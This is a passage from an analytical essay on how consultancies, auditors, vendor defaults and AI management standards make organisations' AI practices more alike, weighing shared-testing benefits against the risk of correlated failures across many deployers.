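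Consultancies know, at least in outline, what a client's competitors are doing, and mimetic pressure makes that knowledge something they can sell. "Most of your peers require human review" is persuasive when nobody knows how much review is enough. Clients may also be imitating their peers when they hire the consultancy. Consultants can also influence which practices count as successful. *Institutional entrepreneurship*, a study of consulting as a profession, cites earlier research on how consultants shape management debate so that their own products appear to be the source of commercial success.

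The big consultancies exert normative pressure through training and recruitment. Powell remembers students at Yale in 1979 changing from the jeans and bright colours they wore to class into white shirts and navy jackets for interviews with Bain, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group. Recruits learn a common way to run a project and often later take jobs with clients. A bank's head of AI risk who used to work for its consultancy may well write the same policy the consultancy would have.

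All three pressures have some experimental support. In *On Iron Cages and Suboptimal Choices*, Bellé, Belardinelli and colleagues asked public employees to choose between two systems that performed equally well. The employees tended to favour whichever one had coercive, mimetic or normative pressure behind it. They sacrificed no performance by going along with the pressure, so the experiment didn't measure how many managers would accept a clearly worse AI product because their peers had bought it.

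### Documents that clients copy

In the 1990s, US accounting rules began to require companies to disclose the estimated value of employee share options. Ernst & Young's guidance on these rules included a sample note denying that the required figures were reliable, and many of its clients published it. Francis and colleagues cite a study by Blacconiere and others, which found that Ernst & Young's clients were four times as likely to publish such a denial as clients of other national audit firms, and that they used the sample wording almost verbatim.

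Most of these companies had presumably read the sample and found that it suited them, but without it many would probably have written something milder or nothing. The big auditors also sell clients access to the guides their own staff use. At the time of the research, Deloitte charged $2,000 for a subscription and Ernst & Young's started at $750. A client could therefore prepare its accounts by its auditor's rules before any auditor had looked at them.

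A consultancy's AI policy template or a standard contract clause could spread in much the same way. Questionnaires also influence the suppliers who answer them. Suppose a consultancy gives thirty clients a list of questions for AI vendors, including whether the vendor tests for bias every year. A vendor that wants to sell to those clients will introduce an annual test, and its other customers will then get a product with the same test. If an averaged audit like those at pymetrics is enough for a vendor to answer yes, all of these customers get the same weak test.

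Nobody seems to have made a count for AI like the one Blacconiere and colleagues made for share options. Researchers could do so without much difficulty for policies that organisations publish. Contracts and questionnaires are mostly confidential, so researchers would need the cooperation of the firms that write them.

### Do clients of one adviser become more alike?

Clients of the same adviser may have been alike before they hired it. Francis and colleagues had to allow for this when they tested whether each big auditor has a "style" that shows up in its clients' accounts.

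They looked at accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that differs from its cash flow, for example because it has made a sale but not yet received the money. Accruals involve judgment, so an auditor can influence them. For each pair of companies *i* and *j* in the same industry and year, they calculated the gap:

*D* = |*A*ᵢ − *A*ⱼ|

where *A* is a company's accruals divided by its total assets at the start of the year. They then compared pairs that had the same Big 4 auditor with pairs that had two different ones, while adjusting for company size, debt, cash flow, growth and other differences. The data cover US companies from 1987 to 2011 and include almost 2.5 million pairs. The average gap was 11.3 percent of assets.

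| Comparison | Difference in the accruals gap |
|---|---|
| Pairs with the same auditor, compared with pairs with different auditors | 0.1 percentage points smaller |
| Pairs after one company joined the other's auditor, compared with the same pairs before | 0.3 to 0.5 points smaller |
| Pairs after one company left an auditor that both had used | No clear change |

The effect is small. Having the same auditor removes less than 1 percent of the average gap between two companies, and joining the same auditor removes around 3 or 4 percent. Francis and colleagues still consider the effect economically important, because a change of 0.4 percent of assets would alter the typical company's operating return by about 5.5 percent. Two companies' quarterly earnings also moved together slightly more closely when they had the same auditor.

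Several checks suggest that the auditors caused at least some of this. Sharing an auditor made no detectable difference to companies' cash flows, which auditors don't control, or to unusual one-off items, for which an audit firm is unlikely to have a standard rule. The main result also held after Francis and colleagues removed industry-specialist auditors, which similar companies might have sought out. The best evidence comes from the pairs in which one company switched auditors, because it compares the same two companies before and after the switch. But a new finance chief might have changed both the auditor and the accounting.

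Francis and colleagues have no explanation for why leaving an auditor did not make companies less alike. Perhaps a company keeps its old auditor's methods wherever the new one doesn't object. If so, the same might happen with AI practices. A client that dismisses its integrator will probably go on using the workflow the integrator built, so two clients could stay alike for years after one of them leaves the integrator.

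Later research suggests that the individuals involved matter more than the firm. *Audit Partner Style and Financial Statement Comparability* (2024) finds that the average gap between companies' abnormal accruals (accruals beyond what a statistical model predicts) was 12.59 percent smaller when they shared an audit partner, the person in charge of the audit, and 4.4 percent smaller when they shared only a Big 4 office. *Auditor style and financial reporting similarity* finds that companies with the same auditor report more of the same line items. For AI, having the same people work on both projects may therefore make two insurers' practices more alike than simply hiring the same firm, such as Accenture.

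These percentages do not apply directly to AI. A client can ignore a consultancy's advice, while an auditor can refuse to approve a client's accounts, which suggests that consultancies have a weaker effect. But an integrator could easily influence workflows more than an auditor influences profits, because the integrator builds the system itself, while the auditor checks accounts that the client has prepared.

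### How alike are AI policies and disclosures?

Published AI policies tend to cover the same subjects in different words. In *Policies in Parallel?*, Becker, Simon and Crum (2023) collected 52 policies from news organisations in twelve countries. Ninety percent required some transparency about the use of AI, 85 percent required human supervision, and 92 percent had no mechanism for enforcing the rules. By contrast, earlier research had found little similarity among newsrooms' social media policies.

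Becker and colleagues also compared the wording of the policies. They broke each text into five-word sequences and calculated a distance for every pair of texts, from 0 if all their sequences were the same to 1 if they had none in common. The most common distance was above 0.6 for AI policies and between 0.4 and 0.6 for a set of ten general editorial guidelines, so the AI policies were less alike. Newsrooms have had much longer to borrow from each other's editorial guidelines. The researchers machine-translated 31 of the AI policies into English, which could have added or removed some similarity.

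Becker and colleagues think that newsrooms imitated one another, and cite the BBC and the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk as early models, but they acknowledge that they can't prove this. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and most of the policies with a known date appeared in 2023, so many newsrooms were facing the same new problem at once. Editors who already believed in accuracy and accountability might all have decided on human supervision without reading anyone else's policy. Becker and colleagues did not test whether newsrooms with similar policies had a common adviser. Only 17 percent of the policies mention working with outsiders such as technology companies, consultants or researchers.

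The newsrooms' policies also shared a gap, since fewer than one in ten mentioned dependence on technology companies. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, a more recent review of research, concludes that such policies are poorly equipped to deal with subtle biases in third-party tools. An editor required to read every AI summary may catch an invented quotation, but is much less likely to notice that a tool slightly favours one kind of source in every story, in every newsroom that uses it.

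Universities are a useful comparison because a business school and its university are under the same management, which ought to make their policies similar. Manikonda and Outlaw (2026), in *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?*, gathered AI policies from 130 US universities and found only eight with a separate policy for the business school, six of which differed from the university's own. The university policies were mainly concerned with data security and procurement, while the school policies concentrated on teaching and particular tools. The university policies were much alike in tone, with words such as "may" and "can" outnumbering words such as "must" and "prohibited" in 95 percent of them. *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (2025) compares policies from ten European news outlets and ten universities, and also describes significant differences within each sector.

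All of this research has a selection problem. Becker and colleagues approached 207 news organisations and got a quarter of the policies they wanted. Ten newsrooms had a policy but refused to share it, some because they were afraid of looking amateurish. If organisations publish only what they think will look respectable, published policies will be more alike than the rules staff follow.

Annual filings avoid part of this problem, since the law requires listed companies to describe their main risks. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of US companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4 percent in 2020 to 43 percent in 2024. Many of the statements were generic. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. They may have been following a trend,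 although a company can also be at risk from other people's AI.

In the UK the figure rose from 2.8 percent of annual reports in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025. Jaworski and Sutton judged only 4.3 percent of the 2025 reports to be substantive on AI risk, meaning that they described how the harm could occur and gave concrete controls or targets. But pure boilerplate, which could appear unchanged in any company's report, was also uncommon. Most companies that mentioned AI risk named a particular area, such as regulation, but gave no details. Such vague statements resemble each other whether or not the companies behave alike.

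None of these studies links the similarity of AI policies or disclosures to a shared adviser, and no other study seems to. Jaworski and Sutton have published the 24,189 passages they classified, which makes a first test possible. UK annual reports name the company's auditor, so a researcher could check whether companies with the same auditor describe AI risks in more similar words, and whether a company's wording shifts after it changes auditor. Researchers could run the same test on internal rules using *IGGA* (2025), a dataset of 160 companies' guidelines on generative AI from 14 industries. Even a clear result would show more about how wording spreads than about how AI is installed, because independence rules limit how much consulting an auditor can do for a company it audits.

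### What keeps clients different

Clients of one intermediary still have different data, staff and customers. An integrator can install the same claims workflow at two insurers, but if one mostly covers taxis and the other mostly covers retired drivers, their staff will overrule the model in different cases. These differences have a limited effect, as the results from pymetrics's separate models showed.

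Organisations also differ in how developed their AI rules are. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, one bank required human involvement in every AI system, while another organisation was still writing its rules after nearly all its staff had started to use AI. The bank would probably adapt a consultancy's template to fit its existing rule, but the other organisation had fewer rules and might use the template unchanged.

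Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, objects that researchers who followed DiMaggio and Powell concentrated on convergence and overlooked cases where institutions grow apart. Some similarity may also be superficial. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) predicts that law firms will adopt much the same formal procedures for approving AI-written documents, while the way lawyers write and check them will continue to vary from task to task. The newsroom policies fit this prediction quite well, since nearly all require transparency but very few explain how to provide it.

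Competition between advisers also keeps some practices different. Francis and colleagues compared the big auditors' effects on accruals in pairs and found differences in 18 of the 21 comparisons. An adviser with a strong style makes its clients more like each other but less like other firms' clients. If four consultancies each had a quarter of the market, and each gave all its clients one set of AI rules that differed from the others', two clients picked at random would have the same rules only a quarter of the time.

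Even when advisers compete, the parts of a system that they all buy from the same vendor will be alike. Of the roughly 300 UK annual reports in 2025 that mentioned an AI vendor, 98 named Microsoft, about twice as many as named Google, the next most common. If all four consultancies install models through Microsoft's cloud, their clients will start with the same content filter, set to a medium threshold.

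## What is gained when many organisations share defaults and standards?

The main argument for shared defaults and standards is that they give organisations the benefit of work they would never have paid for alone. Few of the organisations that start with Microsoft's content filter, for example, could have built one themselves. Researchers have measured gains of this kind for login security and, less directly, for management advice. None of those measurements concerns AI, so applying them to AI takes some judgement.

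### Sharing the cost of tests and repairs

Suppose a thorough test of the claims product costs £300,000, because experienced staff have to judge thousands of old claims and compare their answers with the model's. Suppose also that the faults it uncovers would have cost each insurer £20,000. An insurer that paid for the test alone would lose £280,000. If the vendor runs the test once and repairs the product for all forty customers, they avoid losses of £800,000 between them. In general, a test that costs *F* and is worth *b* to each of *n* users pays for itself when

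*n* × *b* > *F*

With these invented figures, it takes more than 15 insurers to justify the test.

Only some of the test results carry over from one insurer to another. A model that misreads handwritten repair estimates will misread them for every insurer, but an insurer of taxi fleets still has to check how the product handles taxi claims. Sharing a product makes a good test affordable, but the vendor still needs a reason to pay for it. Most UK financial firms rely on vendors' assurances for the AI they buy, and a vendor whose customers never ask about its tests could quietly save most of the £300,000.

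Rare faults are easier to find in a shared system. If a fault affects one claim in 10,000 and an insurer handles 5,000 claims a year, its staff will see it about once every two years and may take it for a one-off mistake. Across forty such insurers, the fault will occur about 20 times a year, and a vendor that collects complaints could spot the pattern within months and fix the product for all of them. If each insurer had built its own system, each would have to find and fix its own faults, and those with the fewest engineers would probably take the longest.

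Similar systems also reduce how much people have to relearn. A claims handler who changes employers already knows the screens, and an integrator can put a new engineer to work sooner. Regulators and auditors can compare insurers that record the same things. If staff overrule the model on 15 percent of claims at most insurers but on 1 percent at one, that insurer's staff may be approving recommendations without reading them. A regulator couldn't make this comparison if every insurer defined overruling differently.

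### A login setting switched on for everyone

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone app, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. Microsoft, which runs the login system for a great many organisations, spent years trying to persuade them to use it. Weinert (2022), then Microsoft's director of identity security, wrote in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* that this was difficult partly because many companies have no security experts and often no IT team, so nobody there acts on the advice. These companies are often the most vulnerable.

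Microsoft tried to get more business users onto multi-factor authentication by promoting it, then by cutting its price, and finally by making it a default that customers could switch off. In 2023 it published the share of business users who had it at each stage.

| Period | What Microsoft did | Share of users afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2017 | Promoted it | 0.7% |
| From 2018 | Made it free for all customers | 1.8% |
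| From 2019 | Switched it on for new customers | More than 25% |
| From 2022 | Began switching it on for existing customers who had left their security settings alone | Just over 37% |

The move to remote work during the pandemic accounts for some of the growth after 2019. But more than 80 percent of new customers left the default on, as did more than 94 percent of the existing customers who received it. When the same protection was free but optional, hardly anyone used it. Most of these organisations had apparently just not got round to turning it on.

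Microsoft also reported that organisations with the default had 80 percent fewer compromises than those without it. This comparison is hard to interpret. The default mostly went to smaller customers, which have fewer accounts to break into, and Microsoft did not say whether it had adjusted for this. But some organisations without the default had set up multi-factor authentication another way, which would make the default look less effective than it was.

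*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) gives better evidence on how well the protection works. The researchers, who all worked at Microsoft, could not count compromised business accounts directly, because many victims change their password and tell nobody. They took accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022 that specialists had reviewed by hand, and used a random sample to work out roughly what share of all compromised accounts these reviewed cases represented. They then divided the number of confirmed cases by that share to estimate the total.

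For accounts without multi-factor authentication, 15,195 confirmed cases became an estimated 7.1 million, or 1.0071 percent of such accounts. For accounts with it, 1,525 cases became about 59,000, or 0.0079 percent. The reduction in risk is therefore:

1 − 0.0079 ÷ 1.0071 = 99.22 percent

Sampling error makes little difference to the conclusion, even though the researchers scaled 15,195 cases up to 7.1 million. At the least favourable ends of both confidence intervals, the reduction is still about 98.9 percent. A more serious problem is that organisations with multi-factor authentication may be more careful in other ways. Meyer and colleagues partly dealt with this by looking at 7,861 protected accounts that attackers had tried to enter after the passwords leaked. Multi-factor authentication stopped 98.6 percent of these attacks. General carefulness can't explain much of that, because the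 attackers already had the right passwords.

The gain for consumer accounts is smaller but still large. Google reports in *Making you safer with 2SV* that account compromises fell by 50 percent after it automatically enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step verification.

A vendor can replace a default used by millions as easily as it set the first one, so the default need not preserve whatever method was available at the time. Codes sent by text message, for instance, failed against 1.66 percent of the attacks on accounts with leaked passwords, compared with about 1 percent for Microsoft's phone app. In October 2024 Microsoft removed an option that let users put off registering for 14 days, and by mid-2026 it had made passkeys, which are cryptographic keys that replace passwords, the default way to log in. An organisation without an IT team would probably have made neither change.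 Customers benefit only while the vendor keeps reviewing its defaults, since those who never chose a setting are unlikely to notice that it has become outdated.

Multi-factor authentication is an unusually good default because it suits nearly every organisation and it is fairly clear whether it has worked. AI settings are often less straightforward. A self-harm filter strict enough for a school could get in the way of a crisis charity. The closest AI equivalents are probably plain precautions, such as logging what an agent does or having a person approve payments above a certain size. Some security defaults already take AI into account. Mani (2025), in *Ignite’25 Spotlight*, announced a set of baseline settings from Microsoft designed to protect against weaknesses in old configurations and new AI risks that exploit them.

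The login figures are also averages. A shared system can reduce ordinary losses while making a rare, very large loss more likely, and a fall in the number of compromised accounts would not reveal that added risk.

### What happens after companies hire consultants?

Consultancies spread ways of working, and researchers have tried to measure whether their clients do better as a result. Consultancies normally keep their client lists secret, but *What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) identifies the clients of ten large strategy consultancies from Belgian value-added tax records. The records, from 2002 to 2023, list how much each company paid every Belgian supplier. The study leaves out the Big Four accounting firms, because most of their income comes from audit and tax work, and also leaves out clients in finance and government.

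The main analysis covers 296 companies whose spending on these consultancies jumped to at least three times its average over the previous three years and to at least €50,000. On average they spent about €600,000 in the year of the jump, and a year later fewer than 40 percent were still buying.

A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the consultants with anything else that happened in those years, such as an economic recovery. Bijnens and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change at companies that did not hire consultants:

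effect = (clients after − clients before) − (others after − others before)

If output per worker rose by 8 percent at clients and by 4.4 percent at non-clients, the estimated effect would be 3.6 percent. The comparison has to be fair, but typical Belgian companies are much smaller than the clients. The researchers therefore gave some non-clients in the same broad sector more weight than others, so that the weighted group had followed the same trend as the clients before the consultants arrived.

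Labour productivity, measured as value added per worker, was 3.6 percent higher on average over the five years beginning with the year of the jump. The standard error is 1.8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to about 7 percent. Average wages rose by 2.7 percent, which is evidence against the view that consultants mainly help owners take money from workers. Companies that had been less productive gained more. But total factor productivity, a broader measure that also accounts for capital and purchased inputs, did not clearly rise.

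Bijnens and colleagues caution that nobody assigned consultants to companies at random. A company might hire a consultancy because an ambitious new chief executive has just arrived, and productivity might have risen under that person anyway. Matching past trends can't rule this out, because those trends would not reflect the new chief executive's arrival. Studies of this kind usually check whether the two groups were moving in parallel beforehand, but that check can't help here because the researchers chose the weights to make the groups move in parallel.

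Two randomised trials avoid this problem. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* describes a trial with 17 large textile firms around Mumbai that ran 28 plants. Consultants examined all the plants, then spent four months helping 11 randomly chosen firms introduce management practices from a list of 38. These practices were ordinary in American, European and Japanese factories, and included keeping the floor tidy and recording defects by type every day. Defects fell by about half, and productivity rose by 16.6 percent within a year. The researchers estimated that each plant's annual profit rose by about $325,000.

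The other trial took place in the Mexican state of Puebla, where 432 small and medium-sized firms had expressed interest in subsidised consulting. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Boosting Firms’ Productivity in Mexico with Consulting Services*, researchers offered it to 150 firms chosen at random, and 80 accepted. Those 80 met a consultant for four hours a week for a year. A year after the programme, productivity at the firms that received an offer had risen by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the rest. Over five years, employment at the firms that received an offer grew by 57 percent and total wages by 72 percent relative to the comparison group.

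The Indian trial is the better evidence for shared practices, because the consultants brought the same list of practices to every plant. In Mexico, each owner and consultant chose together what to work on. Kellogg Insight's *What a Difference a Year (with a Consultant) Makes* (2018) reports that owners gave researchers very different answers about what had helped, from marketing to pricing to human resources. Those firms gained from advice, but not from adopting the same practices. The Belgian records list payments but not recommendations, so they can't show whether the ten consultancies' clients became more alike.

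The Indian firms also suggest that companies don't reliably adopt good practices from one another without an intermediary, though a sample of 17 firms is limited evidence. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that nine years after the experiment, the plants that had received the advice had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still well ahead of the others. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread from one firm to another.

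All three studies measured the effects of general management advice. Bijnens and colleagues suggest that the gains were smaller in Belgium because its companies were already well managed. If the same holds for AI, a consultancy's standard checklist would most help organisations that currently check nothing. Like a mill that has never recorded its defects, an insurer that has never counted its model's errors would gain more from a first set of checks than from a second or third.

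### What the standards require

Two documents give organisations a common way to manage AI. One is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It is a standard for what ISO (2023) calls an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI, not software. An organisation of any size can use the standard and apply for a certificate.

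To meet the standard, the insurer in the earlier example would first decide which activities its system covers. Its leaders would adopt an AI policy and make particular people responsible. Staff would assess the risks, choose controls and assess how the claims tool could affect individuals and society. They would then monitor the results, run internal audits, report to senior managers and correct any problems. The standard lists controls, and the insurer would have to explain in writing which ones it needs and why it left out the rest.

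The clause numbers and headings are the same as in ISO's other management standards, including those for quality and information security. An auditor who knows one of these standards will know where to look in the others, and so will a compliance officer who moves from another industry.

The US standards agency, NIST, takes a looser approach. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers what a system is for and whom it could affect, "measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers acting on the risks. Each function has specific outcomes. One outcome under "govern" is a plan for failures in high-risk AI from outside suppliers, which would apply directly to the forty insurers. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the framework's actions are not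 a checklist, and organisations may adopt only the parts they want.

An organisation can follow such procedures faithfully and still use a bad system. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from the body that sells the standard in Denmark, explains that the standard covers policies and procedures, not the details of particular applications. Two insurers could therefore hold the same certificate while one wrongly refuses 1 percent of claims and the other 5 percent. The standard itself notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

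Its defenders can answer that an organisation is unlikely to discover a high error rate unless it has a procedure for looking. NIST's framework addresses results more directly, because one of its outcomes is that an organisation has demonstrated a system's performance in conditions similar to actual use. Even so, a certificate is better evidence that someone is responsible for finding errors than that the system makes few of them. A buyer who wants to know about errors also needs the test results.

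More specific tests in a standard would become outdated sooner. A test written in 2023 for a chatbot would be of little use for an agent that makes payments, whereas a requirement to assess risks applies to both. ISO/IEC 42001 is still in its first edition, and its vague wording probably helps it last.

NIST is revising its framework, partly because technology has changed and partly because the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those changes will reach everyone who relies on the current version. The framework is voluntary, so organisations can keep the old wording, but a consultancy that updates its templates to match the new edition may make that choice for many of them.

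### How the standards reach clients

A small insurer that never reads either document can still get much of the content through a consultancy that turns the clauses into a policy, a risk register and a form for assessing new tools. A vendor can also pass on some of its own compliance. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) reports that Microsoft's AI assistant for office work obtained the ISO certificate in March 2025. Microsoft tells customers seeking a certificate for their own use of the assistant that they can rely on this one in their assessment. It covers Microsoft's work on the product, so the customer still has to manage things such as which staff use the assistant and what they do with its answers.

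Large buyers also push standards onto their suppliers. Epic IT, an Australian IT consultancy, says Microsoft requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification from suppliers whose services involve "sensitive use" of AI. Schellman, a firm that sells audits for this certification, gives legal or psychological effects on individuals as examples of sensitive use. Other suppliers that use AI can offer the certificate in place of a separate assessment. Microsoft's *SSPA Program Guide* warns that suppliers who don't complete their compliance tasks within 90 days risk losing their place in the company's payment system.

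Advisory firms then help suppliers comply. BDO's *A Beginner’s Guide to Microsoft’s SSPA Program and Independent Assessments* advises them to start at once, because an independent assessment can take four to eight weeks. One buyer's requirement can also benefit the supplier's other customers, as with the questionnaires that consultancies write.

Rules that spread this way can favour large companies. If certification cost £50,000, it would take 5 percent of annual revenue at a firm that earns £1 million and 0.005 percent at one that earns £1 billion. Large companies can also spare more people to help write the rules. NIST drafted its framework through three workshops, public comments on two drafts and many small meetings, and a five-person software firm would have struggled to keep up. Microsoft's supplier rules favour Microsoft more directly, since Schellman notes that they exempt Copilot,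 the company's own AI assistant. The exemption may be reasonable, because Microsoft already knows how Copilot works, but it gives suppliers a reason to prefer Copilot to a rival's product.

Open consultation at least gives small firms a chance to object, which they don't have when a vendor sets a default privately. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets an organisation leave out controls it doesn't need, so a small firm with one low-risk tool should have less to do than a bank with two hundred tools. The small firm can save more work by buying from a certified vendor and reusing the vendor's documents, though this sends more business to vendors that could afford a certificate.

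## When does sharing one system leave a group worse off?

A small firm that buys from a large, certified vendor may well get a more reliable system than it could build itself. If a thousand firms do the same, each is safer, but one fault can stop them all at once. Whether the group gains or loses depends mainly on how much worse it is for organisations to fail together than one at a time.

### A thousand systems or one

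In this hypothetical example, 1,000 deployers each run a separate AI system with a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the group should expect 20 a year. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, so there will rarely be fewer than 10 failures or more than 30.

All the deployers then switch to one better system. It has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, and when it fails, it fails for everyone. The expected number of failures drops to 10 a year, but on average 99 years out of 100 have none and the other has 1,000.

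If every failure does the same harm whatever happens elsewhere, the switch halves the expected harm. But suppose that harm grows with the square of *K*, the number of deployers that fail together, so that two failures at once are four times as bad as one. For *N* deployers, the expected harm is then:

E(*K*²) = *N* × *p* + *N* × (*N* − 1) × *p*₂

Here *p* is the chance that a given deployer fails and *p*₂ is the chance that two given deployers both fail. With separate systems, *p*₂ is 0.02 × 0.02, and the expected harm is 20 + 999,000 × 0.0004, or about 420. With the shared system, *p*₂ is 0.01, because if one deployer fails the other does too. The expected harm is then 10 + 999,000 × 0.01, or 10,000, which is about 24 times as high as with separate systems.

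Between these two cases there is an exponent *s* at which the group would be equally well off either way. The number of separate failures stays close to 20, so the expected harm from separate systems is about 20*ˢ*, and from the shared system it is 0.01 × 1,000*ˢ*. Setting the two equal gives:

50*ˢ* = 100, so *s* = ln 100 ÷ ln 50 ≈ 1.18

With an exponent of 1.18, not much above 1, doubling the number of simultaneous failures multiplies the harm by about 2.3 instead of 2. The shared system halves the number of failures, so it leaves the group worse off once each of a thousand simultaneous failures does more than twice the harm of each of twenty. The calculation slightly favours the shared system, because it treats the 20 separate failures as simultaneous when they would be spread over the year.

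The right exponent depends on what has failed. If a model misreads repair estimates and costs each claimant £50, a thousand times as many mistakes do roughly a thousand times the harm, so the exponent is about 1. It is higher when hospital systems fail together, because ambulances can't take patients to the next hospital if its system is also down. The exponent could also be below 1, because engineers can repair a shared system once for everybody.

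Experience is a poor guide to which arrangement is better. The shared system has a 90 percent chance of running for ten years without failing (0.99¹⁰), while the separate systems would fail about 200 times in that period. Anyone comparing their records would probably recommend the shared system, whatever the exponent.

Researchers have used this kind of exponent to study bank failures. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* points out that a bank lowers its own risk of failure by diversifying its investments, but banks that diversify in similar ways become exposed to the same losses. Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) describes the regulators' dilemma that making individual banks safer may make the financial system more dangerous. *Contagion and Stability in Financial Networks* (2016) measures cost the same way, as the number of failed banks raised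 to a power of at least 1.

Banks can also bring each other down by failing to repay loans, but *Network versus portfolio structure in financial systems* (2013) separates this from what it calls simultaneity risk, which exists even if banks never deal with each other. The forty insurers that use one claims product face simultaneity risk, because they could all fail on the same day even if none of them does business with another.

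### What diversity buys

Few real groups are at either extreme. Suppose the better system still has a 1 percent chance of failing each deployer in a given year, but most causes are local, such as a faulty connection to the deployer's own records. Only a tenth of the risk, or 0.1 percent a year, comes from something that stops everyone.

| Arrangement | Expected failures a year | Expected harm if harm grows with the square |
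|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate systems, each with a 2% risk | 20 | 420 |
| One shared system with a 1% risk, all of it common | 10 | 10,000 |
| One shared system with a 1% risk, a tenth of it common | 10 | 1,090 |
| Ten systems with a 1% risk, each used by 100 deployers | 10 | 1,090 |

Making nine-tenths of the risk local removes almost nine-tenths of the harm. Most of the remaining harm comes from a fault common to the whole group that occurs once in a thousand years, a risk of 0.1 percent a year. For the shared system to do as little harm as the separate ones, that risk would have to fall to about 0.03 percent a year.

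Using ten independent systems has nearly the same effect, because two deployers picked at random then have about a one in ten chance of sharing a system. If all the systems have a 1 percent risk, the expected harm is approximately:

100 + 9,900 × *H*

where *H* is the concentration score described earlier, the chance that two deployers use the same system. Moving from one system to two equally popular ones cuts the harm from 10,000 to 5,050, and moving to four cuts it to 2,575. It takes 31 to get below 420. The UK financial survey implied a score between 0.21 and 0.62 for cloud providers, which would put the harm at roughly 2,200 to 6,200 if each provider's failure stopped all its customers.

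However, diversity helps much less if the alternatives are worse. If the thousand deployers split evenly between two systems that each have a 2 percent risk, the expected harm is 10,200, slightly more than if they had all stayed with the one better system.

The formula also assumes that different systems fail independently, and different AI models may not. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a version of the same mathematics for models that act alike only some of the time. If each of *N* models makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is:

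(1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ *N* + ρ × σ²

Adding models shrinks the part before the plus sign towards zero. It does nothing to the part after it, which is a floor.

To measure the floor, Ross and colleagues asked seven language models to trade a share in 64 scenarios. They removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between the share's price and its true value, then compared what remained. A single model had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010. Averaging eight models would therefore reduce the variance to about 0.011, and adding a thousand more would hardly reduce it further. Models that scored higher on general tests were more alike, but having the same developer made no clear difference. The link with capability is less certain than the floor because it rests on only 21 overlapping pairs of models.

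In a simulated market, acting alike did no harm when the language models had accurate information. Prices followed the share's true value more closely as the models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every model read the same false commentary, saying the share was worth 25 to 30 percent less than it appeared, pricing errors in an all-model market rose to five to seven times the baseline. The simulation used Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 models, and newer models may be harder to fool. Still, a deployer that buys a second model as a safeguard can't count on it to make different mistakes from the first if both read the same documents.

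### Two firms and one ranking

In all these examples, the group loses only if somebody fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that sharing an algorithm can also leave a group worse off when the algorithm works as intended.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same candidates. The firms agree on what makes a good employee but can't observe it directly, so they rely on rankings that contain errors. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order. The first takes its top-ranked candidate, and the second takes the highest candidate on its own ranking who is still available.

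An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Anna is an excellent candidate, and Ben and Carla are equally ordinary, so a firm's result depends only on whether it hires Anna. A firm's own staff rank her first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent. The algorithm ranks her first 70 percent of the time, second 15 percent and last 15 percent. Both put Ben and Carla in random order.

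If both firms use their own staff, the first firm to choose hires Anna 60 percent of the time. Otherwise it hires, say, Ben. The second firm then hires Anna if its own staff ranked her first, or second behind Ben, which has a 60 + 10 = 70 percent chance. The chance that one of the firms hires Anna is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88 percent.

If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires first gets Anna 70 percent of the time. The other firm has the same list, so it gets her only if she is second on it, which happens 15 percent of the time. One of the two firms therefore hires her 85 percent of the time. The algorithm is better at spotting Anna, but when it fails to rank her first, the second firm finds her only half the time by taking the next name on the same list. A fresh opinion would find her 70 percent of the time.

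Each firm still has good reason to use the algorithm. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring Anna, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. If both use it, however, each has a 42.5 percent chance of hiring Anna, compared with 44 percent if neither does. The two firms do best together when only one uses the algorithm, because Anna is then hired 91 percent of the time, but neither firm wants to be the one without it.

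Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that sharing one system can leave firms worse off however accurate their own staff are, provided two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either ranking is still better on average than the second candidate on that same ranking. Second, a firm does better when the rival that hires before it is less accurate, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate available.

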